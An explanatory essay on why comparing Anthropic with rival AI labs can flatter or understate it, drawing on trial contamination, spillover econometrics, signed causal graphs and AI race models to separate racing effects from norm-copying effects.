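# Which way contaminated comparisons with rivals bias judgments of a safety-motivated AI lab

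## What it means to judge a safety lab against its rivals

A safety-motivated AI lab is a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and gives reducing the risks of AI as a main reason for doing so. The best-known example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People often judge Anthropic by comparing its conduct with that of rivals such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But those rivals have spent five years competing with Anthropic for customers and staff and reading what it publishes. Anthropic has probably influenced some of what they do now, so people are partly comparing it with behavior it helped cause.

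The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, gives a typical verdict. In July 2026 its seven reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of nine companies, a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) came next, both with a C. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so Anthropic's C+ did not depend on how the other companies did. But the claim that "Anthropic is more careful than its competitors" rests on the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so it depends on OpenAI's score as much as on Anthropic's.

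That statement needs no further assumption as a description of July 2026. But a reader who takes the 0.38 points as a measure of what Anthropic's safety mission is worth also assumes that OpenAI would still have scored about 2.28 in a world without Anthropic, which no panel can grade.

Some verdicts combine a relative standard with an absolute one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a long blog commentary on the company, allows that it is possible to be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Only the first half of that verdict depends on rivals. Calling Anthropic "insufficient" compares it with the size of the problem, so that judgment would stand even if every other lab closed.

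### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

It is natural to compare Anthropic with its rivals because its reason for existing rests on that comparison. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the strain between the company's mission and its commercial growth, divides the reasoning into two parts. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, so it is better to have some of them there. The second is that a careful lab at the frontier can lead the others to be more careful.

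Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had also argued that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need an institution that has such models. Critics dispute what follows from this argument. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), summarizes it as a claim that the leaders of AI companies can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that could ever justify building the technology, but holds that anyone who does build it has an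 even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

The second half is called the "race to the top". In the post announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described this as the converse of a race to the bottom, because a race to the top gives companies incentives to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. The policy is a frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. Anthropic released the first version in September 2023 to encourage such a race, hoping that other companies would write similar frameworks.

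*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is supposed to pull its rivals toward safer practices. Amodei argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight, and that responsible practices attract good staff. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Amodei reports that after a few such messages the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. This is testimony from the person with most reason to believe it, and a rival can become interested in a practice without adopting it. But it describes a specific causal mechanism, which outsiders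 could check by asking the rivals' recruiters.

Some people interpret "race to the top" differently. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), a round-up of press opinion, relays Jasmine Sun's summary in *The New York Times* that Amodei believes human survival depends on Anthropic building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors do. Amodei rejects the reading of the phrase as a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If Anthropic's plan is to finish first, a wider gap in care between it and its rivals strengthens the case for the company, because one of those rivals would otherwise win. But if the plan is to raise rivals' standards, the gap should shrink as the plan succeeds, and complete success would leave Anthropic looking no better than the other labs.

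In the same essay, Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a company that leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So the lead that helps Anthropic raise its rivals' standards also speeds up their work, and one should expect to find both effects in the same rivals.

The same difficulty applies to OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, began on safety grounds. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) remembers early OpenAI as mostly focused on "not ending the world" rather than on shipping a practical product.

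### Comparators, counterfactuals and contamination

Medical researchers know a version of this problem. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a school trial of a programme to get pupils to brush their teeth. One year group received a lesson and text messages, and another year group in the same school received neither. The second group is the comparator, the group against which researchers measure the programme's effect. They want to know how pupils would have brushed if the programme had never run in their school. This is a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had one thing been different. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers use the comparator in its place.

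The comparison group becomes a worse stand-in when the programme influences its pupils, which is called contamination. They may hear schoolmates discussing the text messages and look for something similar, or the school may accidentally give the lesson to the wrong year. These pupils then brush better than they otherwise would have, so the two groups look more alike and the programme seems to do less than it does.

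Contamination is common even where researchers plan against it. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covered 234 articles on trials in mental health. Only 23 trials had counted how many people in the comparison group received the treatment, and the median in those trials was 13%. The usual remedy is to assign whole clusters of people to one group or the other, which in the tooth-brushing case means whole schools. Researchers can't do this with AI labs, because there is only one frontier and the few companies on it recruit from the same pool of people and read the same papers.

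For an AI lab being judged, the comparator is the rival lab it is compared with. The counterfactual is how that rival would have behaved if the judged lab had never existed, and contamination is any change the judged lab caused in the rival's conduct. The "never existed" standard also has a precedent in medicine. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, assessments of whether a treatment is worth its cost commonly call for a comparison with a world in which the treatment is unavailable.

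The analogy fails in one respect. Contamination in these trials gives the comparison group some of the treatment, which makes the two groups more alike, but a lab can also make its rivals less like itself. Suppose the pupils who had the lesson gave up sweets and handed them to the other year group. The comparison group's teeth would get worse, and the lesson would look better than it was. Competition between AI labs may have the same effect if a careful lab's products frighten a rival into cutting its testing short.

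### Three questions that one comparison cannot answer together

People who say that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors may be answering any of three questions.

- Is the lab more careful than its rivals are now? The answer is the observed gap, the difference between the lab's care and the rivals' actual care.
- Is it more careful than they would have been without it? The answer is the clean gap, the difference between the lab's care and the care of rivals it had never touched.
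- Did its existence make the industry more careful? The answer is the lab's total influence, which counts the changes it caused in its rivals as well as its own conduct.

A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs the observed gap, and so does an engineer choosing between two job offers. Someone who wants to know whether a safety mission makes a company behave differently from an ordinary AI company needs the clean gap. A donor or legislator wondering whether the world should want such labs needs the total influence. Anthropic's own case also concerns total influence, since Amodei argues that a company run this way could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without Anthropic.

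The philosopher Joe Carlsmith kept the questions apart in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written on moving from a grant-making foundation to the company. Comparing the labs as they stand, Carlsmith felt more comfortable working at Anthropic than at some competitors because of its attitude to safety. Carlsmith considered separately whether Anthropic is good for the world, weighing the useful things it is unusually likely to do against its part in worsening the race and shortening the time available. Imagining the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, Carlsmith felt worse about the version without it, but was "less sure than I'd like to be" that the company does net good. The lower confidence seems right, because one can look up what the labs are doing but has to imagine the landscape without Anthropic, including where its founders would have worked and what its investors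 would have funded instead.

Contamination doesn't make the observed gap inaccurate. If a rival tests its models badly, its customers bear the risk whether or not Anthropic provoked the bad testing. Contamination misleads when someone reports the observed gap, the only one we can see, as an answer to either of the other questions.

### Two biases in opposite directions

If a rival hears of a coming Claude release and drops a month of safety testing to launch first, the gap in safety practices between the two companies grows even though Anthropic's own conduct hasn't changed. The result is a flattering bias, because Anthropic looks better than it would against a rival it had not influenced. If a rival instead reads Anthropic's safety framework and writes a similar one, the gap shrinks, again with no change at Anthropic. This produces an understating bias, which makes Anthropic look less distinctive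 than it is.

The observed gap is an even worse guide to total influence, because contamination moves the two in opposite directions. If the rival drops its testing in response to Anthropic, the industry becomes less careful but Anthropic's lead widens. The lead narrows if the rival copies Anthropic's framework, even though the industry becomes more careful. Someone who tracked only the lead would therefore give Anthropic more credit when it had done damage, and would credit a lab for being the only responsible company left even if it had provoked all its competitors into recklessness.

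Both effects can act on the same rival. A company might publish a safety framework because Anthropic had one, then loosen it because Anthropic was gaining customers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some of them made their conditions depend on what competitors do. When both effects are present, they offset each other, and the direction of the remaining error depends on which is larger.

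It is hard to measure how much Anthropic has contributed to racing and how much it has raised standards. Evidence of racing would include rivals' launch dates compared with Anthropic's, testing periods that shrank as a competing release approached, clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor lacks them, and accounts from people who were present when decisions were made. Evidence of raised standards would include the dates on which rivals adopted safety frameworks, wording or methods they borrowed, and laws that Anthropic helped to pass and that bind everyone.

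A change in a rival counts as contamination only if it would not have happened without Anthropic, and dates alone cannot show that. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Two Anthropics* points out that the similarity could instead come from parallel work under similar regulatory pressure, in which case Anthropic gets no credit for it. Blame is also uncertain, because OpenAI and Google had each other to race against, and a hurried launch that followed a Claude release might have been just as hurried without it.

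Evidence that rivals copy a lab's safety policies is also usually easier to find than evidence that they cut corners. A company that copies a policy usually publishes the result, and the lab it copied has good reason to point this out, while a company that cuts a test short has no such reason to announce it. A tally of documented cases will therefore probably include a larger share of the copying than of the corner-cutting.

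## The arithmetic of the two opposing biases

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define an effect as what happened to people who received a treatment minus what would have happened to them without it (the counterfactual). A comparison group gives a sound estimate of this difference only if the treatment did not affect that group.

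Statisticians call this condition the no-interference assumption. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments on politics and government, explains it with an imaginary study of 50 villages, some of which get a vaccination programme. Each village has two potential outcomes, its health with the programme and its health without it. Under the assumption, which outcome occurs depends only on whether that village gets the programme. In symbols, if zᵢ is village i's assignment and Z is the list of all 50 assignments, changing the other villages' assignments while zᵢ stays fixed does not change the outcome yᵢ(zᵢ, Z).

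Vaccines violate the assumption because a vaccinated village passes fewer infections to neighboring villages. EGAP calls this a spillover. A safety-motivated lab's effect on its rivals' conduct is also a spillover, and economists have worked out how much error spillovers cause.

### Butts's decomposition

*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) examines a common design in which researchers take the change over time in places that got a policy and subtract the change in places that did not. Suppose employment grows by 8% in counties where a factory opens, and every county would have grown by 2% if no factory had opened anywhere. The factories added 6 points. If the new workers spend money in neighboring counties and raise employment growth there to 3%, the researcher subtracts 3 from 8 and reports an effect of 5 points. If people instead leave the neighboring counties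 to work at the factories, and growth there drops to 1%, the researcher reports 7 points.

Butts's Proposition 1 gives the general rule:

estimate = direct effect + spillover onto treated units − spillover onto controls

estimate = total effect − spillover onto controls

The direct effect is what a treatment does to a unit (here, a county) when no other treated unit is near enough to affect it. The spillover onto treated units is what they gain or lose from one another's treatment, as when several factories in a region learn from each other. These two add up to the total effect, which is the difference between how the treated units did and how they would have done if no unit had been treated. The spillover onto controls is the same difference for the untreated units. It enters with a minus sign because the researcher subtracts everything that happened to the controls, including the part that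 the treatment caused.

Subtracting the spillover shrinks the estimate toward zero if the spillover has the same sign as the total effect, and inflates it if the sign is opposite. This also holds for harmful treatments, so a policy that destroys jobs looks milder than it is when it also destroys jobs in the comparison counties.

The main condition for the proposition is parallel trends, which means that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received the treatment.

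### Rival labs in place of counties

Let L be the judged lab's care score and R₀ the score its rival would have had if the lab had never existed. The lab raised the rival's score by n through example, shared methods or advocacy, and lowered it by r through competition. The rival's actual score R is therefore

R = R₀ + n − r

The observed gap is L − R and the clean gap is L − R₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

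observed gap − clean gap = r − n

The spillover onto the rival is n − r, so this is Butts's correction with its minus sign. The comparison overstates the lab's distinctiveness exactly when r is greater than n and understates it when n is greater. When they are equal, the comparison is accurate even if the lab influenced its rival. For example, if the lab raised its rival's score by 20 points and also lowered it by 20, the gap would not change.

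L drops out of the result. The error depends entirely on what the rival would have done otherwise, so measuring every company's present conduct perfectly would not reduce it.

The analogy between counties and labs is inexact. A county without a factory still has an employment rate, but a lab that never existed has no care score, so the clean gap replaces Butts's total effect. That gap measures the effect of a safety mission on a company only if the same company without the mission would have behaved like the untouched rival. This assumption is the equivalent of parallel trends, and it is open to doubt because the people who founded Anthropic might have run a cautious company whatever its stated purpose. The algebra also holds L fixed, although rivals influence the lab too.

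EGAP notes that the bias in its village example shrinks as more villages get the programme, because the treated villages then gain from their neighbors about as much as the untreated ones do. With a single lab, the bias doesn't shrink this way because there is no second treated lab to receive the same spillovers.

Butts's usual remedy is to compare treated places with controls too far away to feel the treatment. EGAP describes a similar design, with villages at least 75 km apart. Both depend on spillovers fading with distance. Butts warns that this fails when a shock runs through a whole economy, and a major model release is closer to that kind of shock than to a new factory. A company far enough from the frontier that Anthropic has hardly affected it, perhaps a maker of industrial software, would differ from OpenAI in so many other ways that its conduct would be weak evidence of what OpenAI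 would have done without Anthropic. Butts describes the same trade-off for distant counties, which escape the spillover but may already have been on a different path from the treated counties.

### Total influence

Butts recommends the total effect to national policymakers, who want to know what a whole programme achieved. But the total effect is defined as an average over treated units only, so it leaves out the counties that lost workers to the factories. A measure of a lab's total influence must also include its effect on rivals.

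Suppose the lab accounts for a share s of the industry's activity, and define the industry's care as the average score weighted by activity. With the lab present, that average is sL + (1 − s)R. For the world without the lab, assume that an ordinary company would have filled its place, taken the same share and behaved like the untouched rival. Then everyone scores R₀, and so does the industry. The difference is

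total influence = sL + (1 − s)R − R₀

total influence = s(L − R) + (R − R₀)

total influence = s × observed gap + (n − r)

The term s × observed gap is the credit for doing part of the industry's work more carefully than today's rivals do it. The term n − r is the change in the rivals themselves. It is added in full, even though rivals do only 1 − s of the work, to correct for the observed gap measuring the lab's share against a rival whose score has already moved. If the calculation starts from the clean gap instead, n − r carries the weight 1 − s, and the total is the same: s × clean gap + (1 − s)(n − r).

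The table uses a share of 0.3 and gives two histories that could explain a lab's score of 70 and a rival's score of 50. In the copying case the rival mostly imitated the lab, and in the racing case it mostly cut corners to keep up.

| | Copying case | Racing case |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's care score | 70 | 70 |
| Rival's actual care score | 50 | 50 |
| Norm effect (n) | 15 | 5 |
| Racing effect (r) | 5 | 25 |
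| Rival's score without the lab | 40 | 70 |
| Observed gap | 20 | 20 |
| Clean gap | 30 | 0 |
| Error in the comparison (r − n) | −10 | +20 |
| Total influence | +16 | −14 |

The lab leads by 20 points in both columns, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying the companies as they are now. In the copying case, the lab is 30 points more careful than the rival would have been without the lab's influence, and the industry is 16 points better off. In the racing case, the rival would have been just as careful as the lab, so the lab deserves no credit for its lead, and the industry is 14 points worse off.

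A comparison can flatter the lab even when the lab's total influence is positive. Total influence turns negative only when r exceeds n by more than s times the observed gap, which is 6 points here. If racing outweighed copying by 3 points, the observed gap would overstate the clean gap by 3, but the lab's existence would still have raised the industry's care by 3. For a smaller lab with a tenth of the industry's activity and the same 20-point lead, the threshold would be only 2 points.

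Two extreme cases involve a lab at 70 and a rival that would have scored 40 on its own. If the rival copies everything, it rises to 70, the observed gap is zero and total influence is +30, the best result these numbers allow unless the rival overtakes the lab. If competition drives the rival down to 10, the lab leads by 60 points and total influence is −12. Each point the rival loses adds a point to the lab's lead and takes 0.7 points from the industry's average. But a gap of zero doesn't prove success, because a lab that is no more careful than anyone else and influences nobody also shows a gap of zero.

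### If nobody would have filled the place

The calculation assumed that an ordinary company would otherwise have done the lab's work. This is close to the first half of Anthropic's own case, that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful labs help to build it. Dropping the assumption changes the answer in two ways.

The size of r, the racing effect, depends on whether another lab would have taken the safety-motivated lab's place. An ordinary replacement would also have competed with the rivals for customers, so r should then include only the extra pressure that the safety-motivated lab added. If no lab would have replaced it, r should include all the pressure from having one more competitor, so the same history gives a larger r and a higher R₀.

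The other is that average care becomes a poor measure, because the industry would have been smaller. A small industry and a large one can have the same average while the large one does more harm. As a rough substitute, let each unit of activity do harm equal to 100 minus the care score of the company behind it. Without the lab, and with no replacement, the harm is (1 − s)(100 − R₀). With the lab it is s(100 − L) + (1 − s)(100 − R). The reduction in harm that the lab brings about is then

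(1 − s)(n − r) − s(100 − L)

The lab now gets no credit for being more careful than its rivals, because no less careful rival would have done its share of the work. Its own activity only counts against it, and only its influence on others can make up for that. With the scores from the table, the copying case falls from +16 to −2 and the racing case from −14 to −23. A lab with these scores would need a norm effect about 13 points larger than its racing effect to break even.

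Partial replacement gives results in between. In the copying case, the lab comes out ahead if an ordinary company would have done more than about a ninth of its work. That is a modest requirement, and the measure also leaves out any good the lab's products do. But someone who thinks the lab enlarged the industry, by attracting investors or proving that a market existed, can't use the simpler formula without first defending the replacement assumption.

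### The textbook threats to validity

Writers on research methods described these errors long before anyone applied them to AI companies. Trochim's *Social Interaction Threats*, part of an online textbook, lists four ways a comparison group that knows about the programme can spoil an experiment.

The norm effect closely matches diffusion, or imitation of treatment, which is the kind of contamination that threatens the tooth-brushing trial. Shadish and colleagues describe the same problem in field experiments, where control units adopt or adapt parts of the treatment. A company can likewise copy only part of a framework, such as its format without its commitments, and then n is smaller than the resemblance suggests.

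Compensatory rivalry raises the comparison group's performance and so narrows the gap, whereas racing widens it. In Trochim's example, pupils who miss out on special mathematics tutoring become jealous and work harder to show the tutored group how well they can do. Their scores rise, and the tutoring looks less useful than it was. Amodei hopes for a similar effect from a race to the top, in which a company tightens its testing because it doesn't want Anthropic to be known as the safe choice. That improvement belongs to n even though competition caused it, because only competition that lowers care counts toward r.

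Resentful demoralization biases a comparison in the same direction as the racing effect. In Trochim's example, pupils in the comparison group learn what they are missing, become discouraged or angry and give up. Their results get worse, so the programme looks better than it is. *14.5 Threats to internal validity*, in a UTA Pressbooks textbook, also presents demoralization and compensatory rivalry as opposite responses to the same knowledge, with controls reducing their efforts in one and increasing them in the other. But the psychology fits AI labs badly. A rival that shortens its safety tests to launch sooner hasn't given up. Unlike the pupils, who have only one thing to do well, it has to divide its staff and time between speed and care. It may be working harder than ever on speed and taking less care as a result.

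Trochim's remaining threat, compensatory equalization, involves the people in charge. For example, parents complain that the tutored class has new computers, so the principal gives the other class something to make up for it. The nearest parallel would be a legislature requiring every developer to adopt a practice that one lab began. This would also narrow the gap, and the lab could claim some of the improvement as part of n if it helped bring the law about.

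Imitation, compensatory rivalry and equalization all make a programme look weaker, and only demoralization makes it look stronger. That count doesn't make an understating bias more likely for AI labs, because the list describes what can happen to pupils and patients. They seldom lose anything when another group does well, whereas a company that falls behind can lose its customers.

### Why the direction is hard to guess

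EGAP warns in its guide to spillovers that it is "generally very difficult to guess the direction of the bias". Researchers often argue that spillovers can only have made their results look too small, or only too large. According to the guide, researchers who make such claims usually assume that the treatment and its spillovers affect every unit in the same way.

AI companies probably don't meet that assumption. Suppose a lab scores 70, and two rivals would each have scored 50 without it. One rival copies the lab and rises to 70, while the other races against it and falls to 40. The lab leads both rivals by 20 when compared with what they would have scored without it. But its observed lead is zero over the copier and 30 over the racer, so a reviewer who compares it with the copier will understate its distinctiveness, and one who compares it with the racer will exaggerate it.

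When the rivals' scores are averaged, the direction of the bias depends on how they are weighted. With equal weights, the average is 55, which is 5 points higher than it would have been, so the comparison makes the lab look worse than it should. If the racer has four times as much business as the copier and the scores are weighted by activity, the average is 46, which is 4 points lower than it would have been, and the same lab looks better than it should. Activity weights are the right ones for measuring total influence, because a careless company with most of the users does most of the harm, but league tables of labs usually give each company one row, whatever its size.

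Trying to measure the spillovers directly, by comparing companies that had more contact with safety-motivated labs with companies that had less, can give an estimate with the wrong sign. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (Leung, 2026) proves that such a comparison can have the opposite sign from every one of the actual spillovers, even in a randomized trial.

Leung's example uses groups of four neighbors and follows the outcome of the first, who always receives the treatment. If one other neighbor is also treated, the outcome is 0 for neighbor 2, 1 for neighbor 3 and 2 for neighbor 4. If two others are treated, it is 1.5 for neighbors 2 and 3, 2.5 for 2 and 4, and 3 for 3 and 4. Going from one treated neighbor to two therefore always raises the outcome. But suppose the trial assigns only two patterns, treating either neighbors 2 and 3 together or neighbor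 4 alone. The researcher finds an outcome of 1.5 with two treated neighbors and 2 with one, and concludes that treated neighbors do harm.

This can happen only if the effect depends on something the researcher's count leaves out, here which neighbor is treated, and the treatments are correlated, so that some combinations occur and others never do. If the trial had assigned treatment to each person independently, the comparison would have come out positive.

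Both conditions are plausible for AI companies. Suppose someone compares a company's conduct in years when it faced two small safety-motivated competitors with its conduct in years when it faced one large, admired one. The company might well have been more careful in the years with one. Safety-motivated competitors would then seem to make a company less careful, even though each of them had made it more careful. Leung also gives conditions that rule out such reversals. One is that treatments are independent of one another once the researcher has controlled for the right variables. That is hard to believe of AI labs, since several were founded by people who had left an older one.

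### Two paths with opposite signs

Epidemiologists often reason about the direction of a bias by drawing a causal graph, in which points stand for variables and arrows for direct influences. *Causal Diagrams: Pitfalls and Tips*, a guide for epidemiologists, explains that an arrow shows that one variable affects another but not whether it raises or lowers it, so an ordinary graph can't show whether a study's estimate is too high or too low. Adding plus or minus signs to the arrows sometimes makes this possible.

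VanderWeele and Robins (2009) give rules for assigning signs to causal arrows and paths in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*. An arrow from X to Y is positive if raising X never lowers Y, whatever the values of Y's other causes, and negative if raising X never raises Y. An arrow that meets neither condition has no sign. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, so two negative arrows in a row make a positive path. If every directed path from X to Y is positive, and the analysis accounts for their common causes, then the expected value of Y never falls as X rises.

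The graph for a safety-motivated lab and its rival has two paths. On the racing path, the lab's existence increases competitive pressure (a positive arrow), which lowers the rival's care (a negative arrow), so the path is negative. On the norm path, the lab's existence increases the supply of published safety methods, which raises the rival's care, so the path is positive. Because the paths have opposite signs, the rule gives no overall sign for the lab's effect on its rival. Adding the observed gap to the graph doesn't resolve this, because a more careful rival means a smaller gap. That last arrow is negative and reverses both paths, so the racing path widens the gap and the norm path narrows it.

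Even the individual arrows are doubtful, because competitive pressure may make one company cut its tests and another advertise its caution. In that case, the arrow from pressure to care has no consistent sign. The graphs also exclude loops, so they can't include the rival's influence back on the lab unless they represent each company separately at each date.

Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, give a more everyday example. A flu shot improves a person's wellbeing by making flu less likely, but reduces it by making pain more likely. The signs of these two effects alone don't determine whether to have the shot. Any conclusion that depends on the answer, such as whether to visit the doctor, is then ambiguous too. In the same way, uncertainty about the sign of n − r makes a donor's choice of whom to fund uncertain.

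The flu question is easy to settle with numbers, because there are only two paths and doctors know roughly how often the shot prevents flu and how often it hurts. There is no comparable data for AI labs.

Rougher information is sometimes enough. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) attributes the ambiguity to the coarseness of qualitative probabilistic networks (QPNs), which keep only the signs of influences. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013) distinguishes strong from weak influences and lets a strong influence prevail over a weak one that opposes it. For a rival lab, knowing that racing was strong and copying weak, or the reverse, would show which way the comparison errs.

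Knowing which of the two influences is stronger doesn't always show whether the lab's total influence is positive. If copying is stronger, the lab leads its rivals, and an ordinary company would otherwise have taken its place, then total influence is positive whatever the exact figures. But if racing is stronger, the answer depends on whether r − n is larger than s times the observed gap, which requires an estimate of how much care the rivals actually gave up.

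## How one lab's care depends on another's: race models and written policy clauses

A safety-motivated lab can make its rivals more or less careful, depending on how the companies respond to one another. Game theorists study this by specifying what each company wants and working out its best response to the others' choices. Some AI companies have also said in advance how they might respond, in policy clauses that let them loosen or tighten their safeguards depending on what a competitor does.

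### A race in which care only costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

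Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, nobody minds who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is larger, the teams tend to be further apart in skill, so a team gains less by dropping its precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams take precautions s and one of them trims its precautions by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

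s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a care level of 0.5. If a third team joins, all three choose 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. On a care scale of 0 to 100, the newcomer's racing effect on each rival is a drop of about 17 points.

Both teams in this race would be better off if they both took full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives each firm's expected payoff as the expected level of safety multiplied by a number that depends only on n and e. For two teams with e = 1, that number is one half, so each team expects 0.25 when both choose a safety level of 0.5, and would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions. But if they agreed to do so, either team could do better still by cutting its precautions while the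 other kept to the agreement. If e were 0.5, both would take full precautions without an agreement.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. The denominator grows with the number of teams, so a new team makes weaker existing teams less careful and never makes any existing team more careful. With e = 0.5, a team with capability 1 lowers s from 0.67 to 0.5 when a third team joins.

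Even so, adding a third team can lower the chance of disaster. If μ is 4, the chance drops from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three, because only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against two opponents than against one. If μ is 1, every team is weak enough to cut its precautions, and the chance rises from 56% to 62.5%. So a new lab can make some of its rivals less careful and still make the world safer by making a careless one less likely to win, an effect that a measure of average care across the industry would miss.

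When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, and its precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by e. A newcomer that ranks third doesn't affect the winner's precautions, but one that arrives just behind or just ahead of the leader leaves the winner with almost no lead, so the winner takes almost no precautions. Adding teams raises the danger on average, because the top two tend to be closer together in a larger field.

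In all three cases, precautions only slow a team down. Customers never prefer the more careful team, and teams never learn safety methods from one another. The model therefore has a racing effect but no norm effect. It can't count as evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI less careful, because Armstrong and colleagues built that direction of effect into the assumptions.

In the model, a careful competitor puts less pressure on its rivals than a careless one with the same capability. When two teams don't know their capabilities and μ and e both equal 1, both start with precautions at 0.5. If one team raises its precautions to 0.7 for reasons of its own, the other's best reply is to rise to about 0.62, because a slower opponent is easier to beat. If the first team instead cuts its precautions to 0.3, the other's best reply is to drop to about 0.43.

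The direction of the racing effect therefore depends on who would have taken Anthropic's place. If nobody would have, the model implies that Anthropic made its rivals less careful. If an equally capable but less careful company would have, the model implies that Anthropic made them more careful, even though they copied nothing from it. The second result holds only if Anthropic's precautions slow it down, because a lab that is both careful and fast doesn't ease the pressure on its rivals.

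### Models in which care can pay

Other models make different assumptions about who suffers when a developer is careless. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of steps to win. Taking precautions reduces a developer's payoff at each step and makes it slower than developers that skip them. A developer's chance of a setback is proportional to how often it has skipped precautions. The setback harms only that developer, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model is equally bad for every team. If the setback is likely enough, developers take precautions out of self-interest, whatever their rivals do, so a new competitor would have little effect on anyone's care.

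*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds customers to the race model. In each round, two companies share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. A company that skips precautions is faster, but the public may find out, in which case nobody adopts its products and it gets nothing.

A single round with made-up numbers shows what this does to a rival. Suppose two companies compete for a benefit of 100, precautions take 2 from a company's share, and skipping them makes a company one and a half times as fast. Two careful companies get 50 each and keep 48. A careless company facing a careful one would get 60, but a 19% chance of being exposed and getting nothing lowers its average to 48.6. A company with a careful rival therefore does slightly better by being careless.

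Against a careless rival, though, a careful company does better than a second careless one. If an exposed company's customers all go to its competitor, the careful company averages 49.4, because it sometimes takes the whole market, while the careless one averages 48.2. Each company therefore wants to be careful only if the other isn't, so one takes the safety niche, the customers who want a careful supplier, and the other leaves it alone. A safety-motivated lab that took the niche first would make its rival less careful. Comparisons with that rival would then flatter the lab, since the rival might have filled the niche itself if the lab hadn't.

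This happens only when the chance of exposure is between about 17.5% and 20%. Below that range neither company is careful, and above it both are.

The result also depends on what customers do after a scandal. Suppose they give up on AI altogether instead of switching to the competitor, and the chance of exposure is 22%. Against a careful rival, a company keeps 48 by being careful and averages 46.8 by being careless. Against a careless rival, it keeps 38 by being careful and averages 39 by being careless. Each company now does best by matching the other, so a careful lab can make its rival careful too. Customers also punish carelessness when they switch to the competitor, but care then becomes a niche rather than something rivals imitate.

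Recruits and regulators can also spread care from one lab to others. Amodei describes recruits who tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This account assumes that applicants compare employers, so that one lab's improvement makes the others less attractive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) an impression from policy discussions that governments find it much easier to require practices that developers already carry out than ones nobody has tried. One lab's voluntary practice may then become a legal minimum for its rivals, but only if policymakers think it will not slow the industry much. That condition excludes much of what the race models are about.

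Recent theory has mostly returned to race models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several, including one in which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources from safety toward speed. They assume a fixed pool of resources, which would be wrong if a safety-motivated lab brought in researchers or money that would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

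In another reviewed model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that rises over time, while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Fear of a shared disaster can hold both firms back, so a rival's existence doesn't determine the result by itself.

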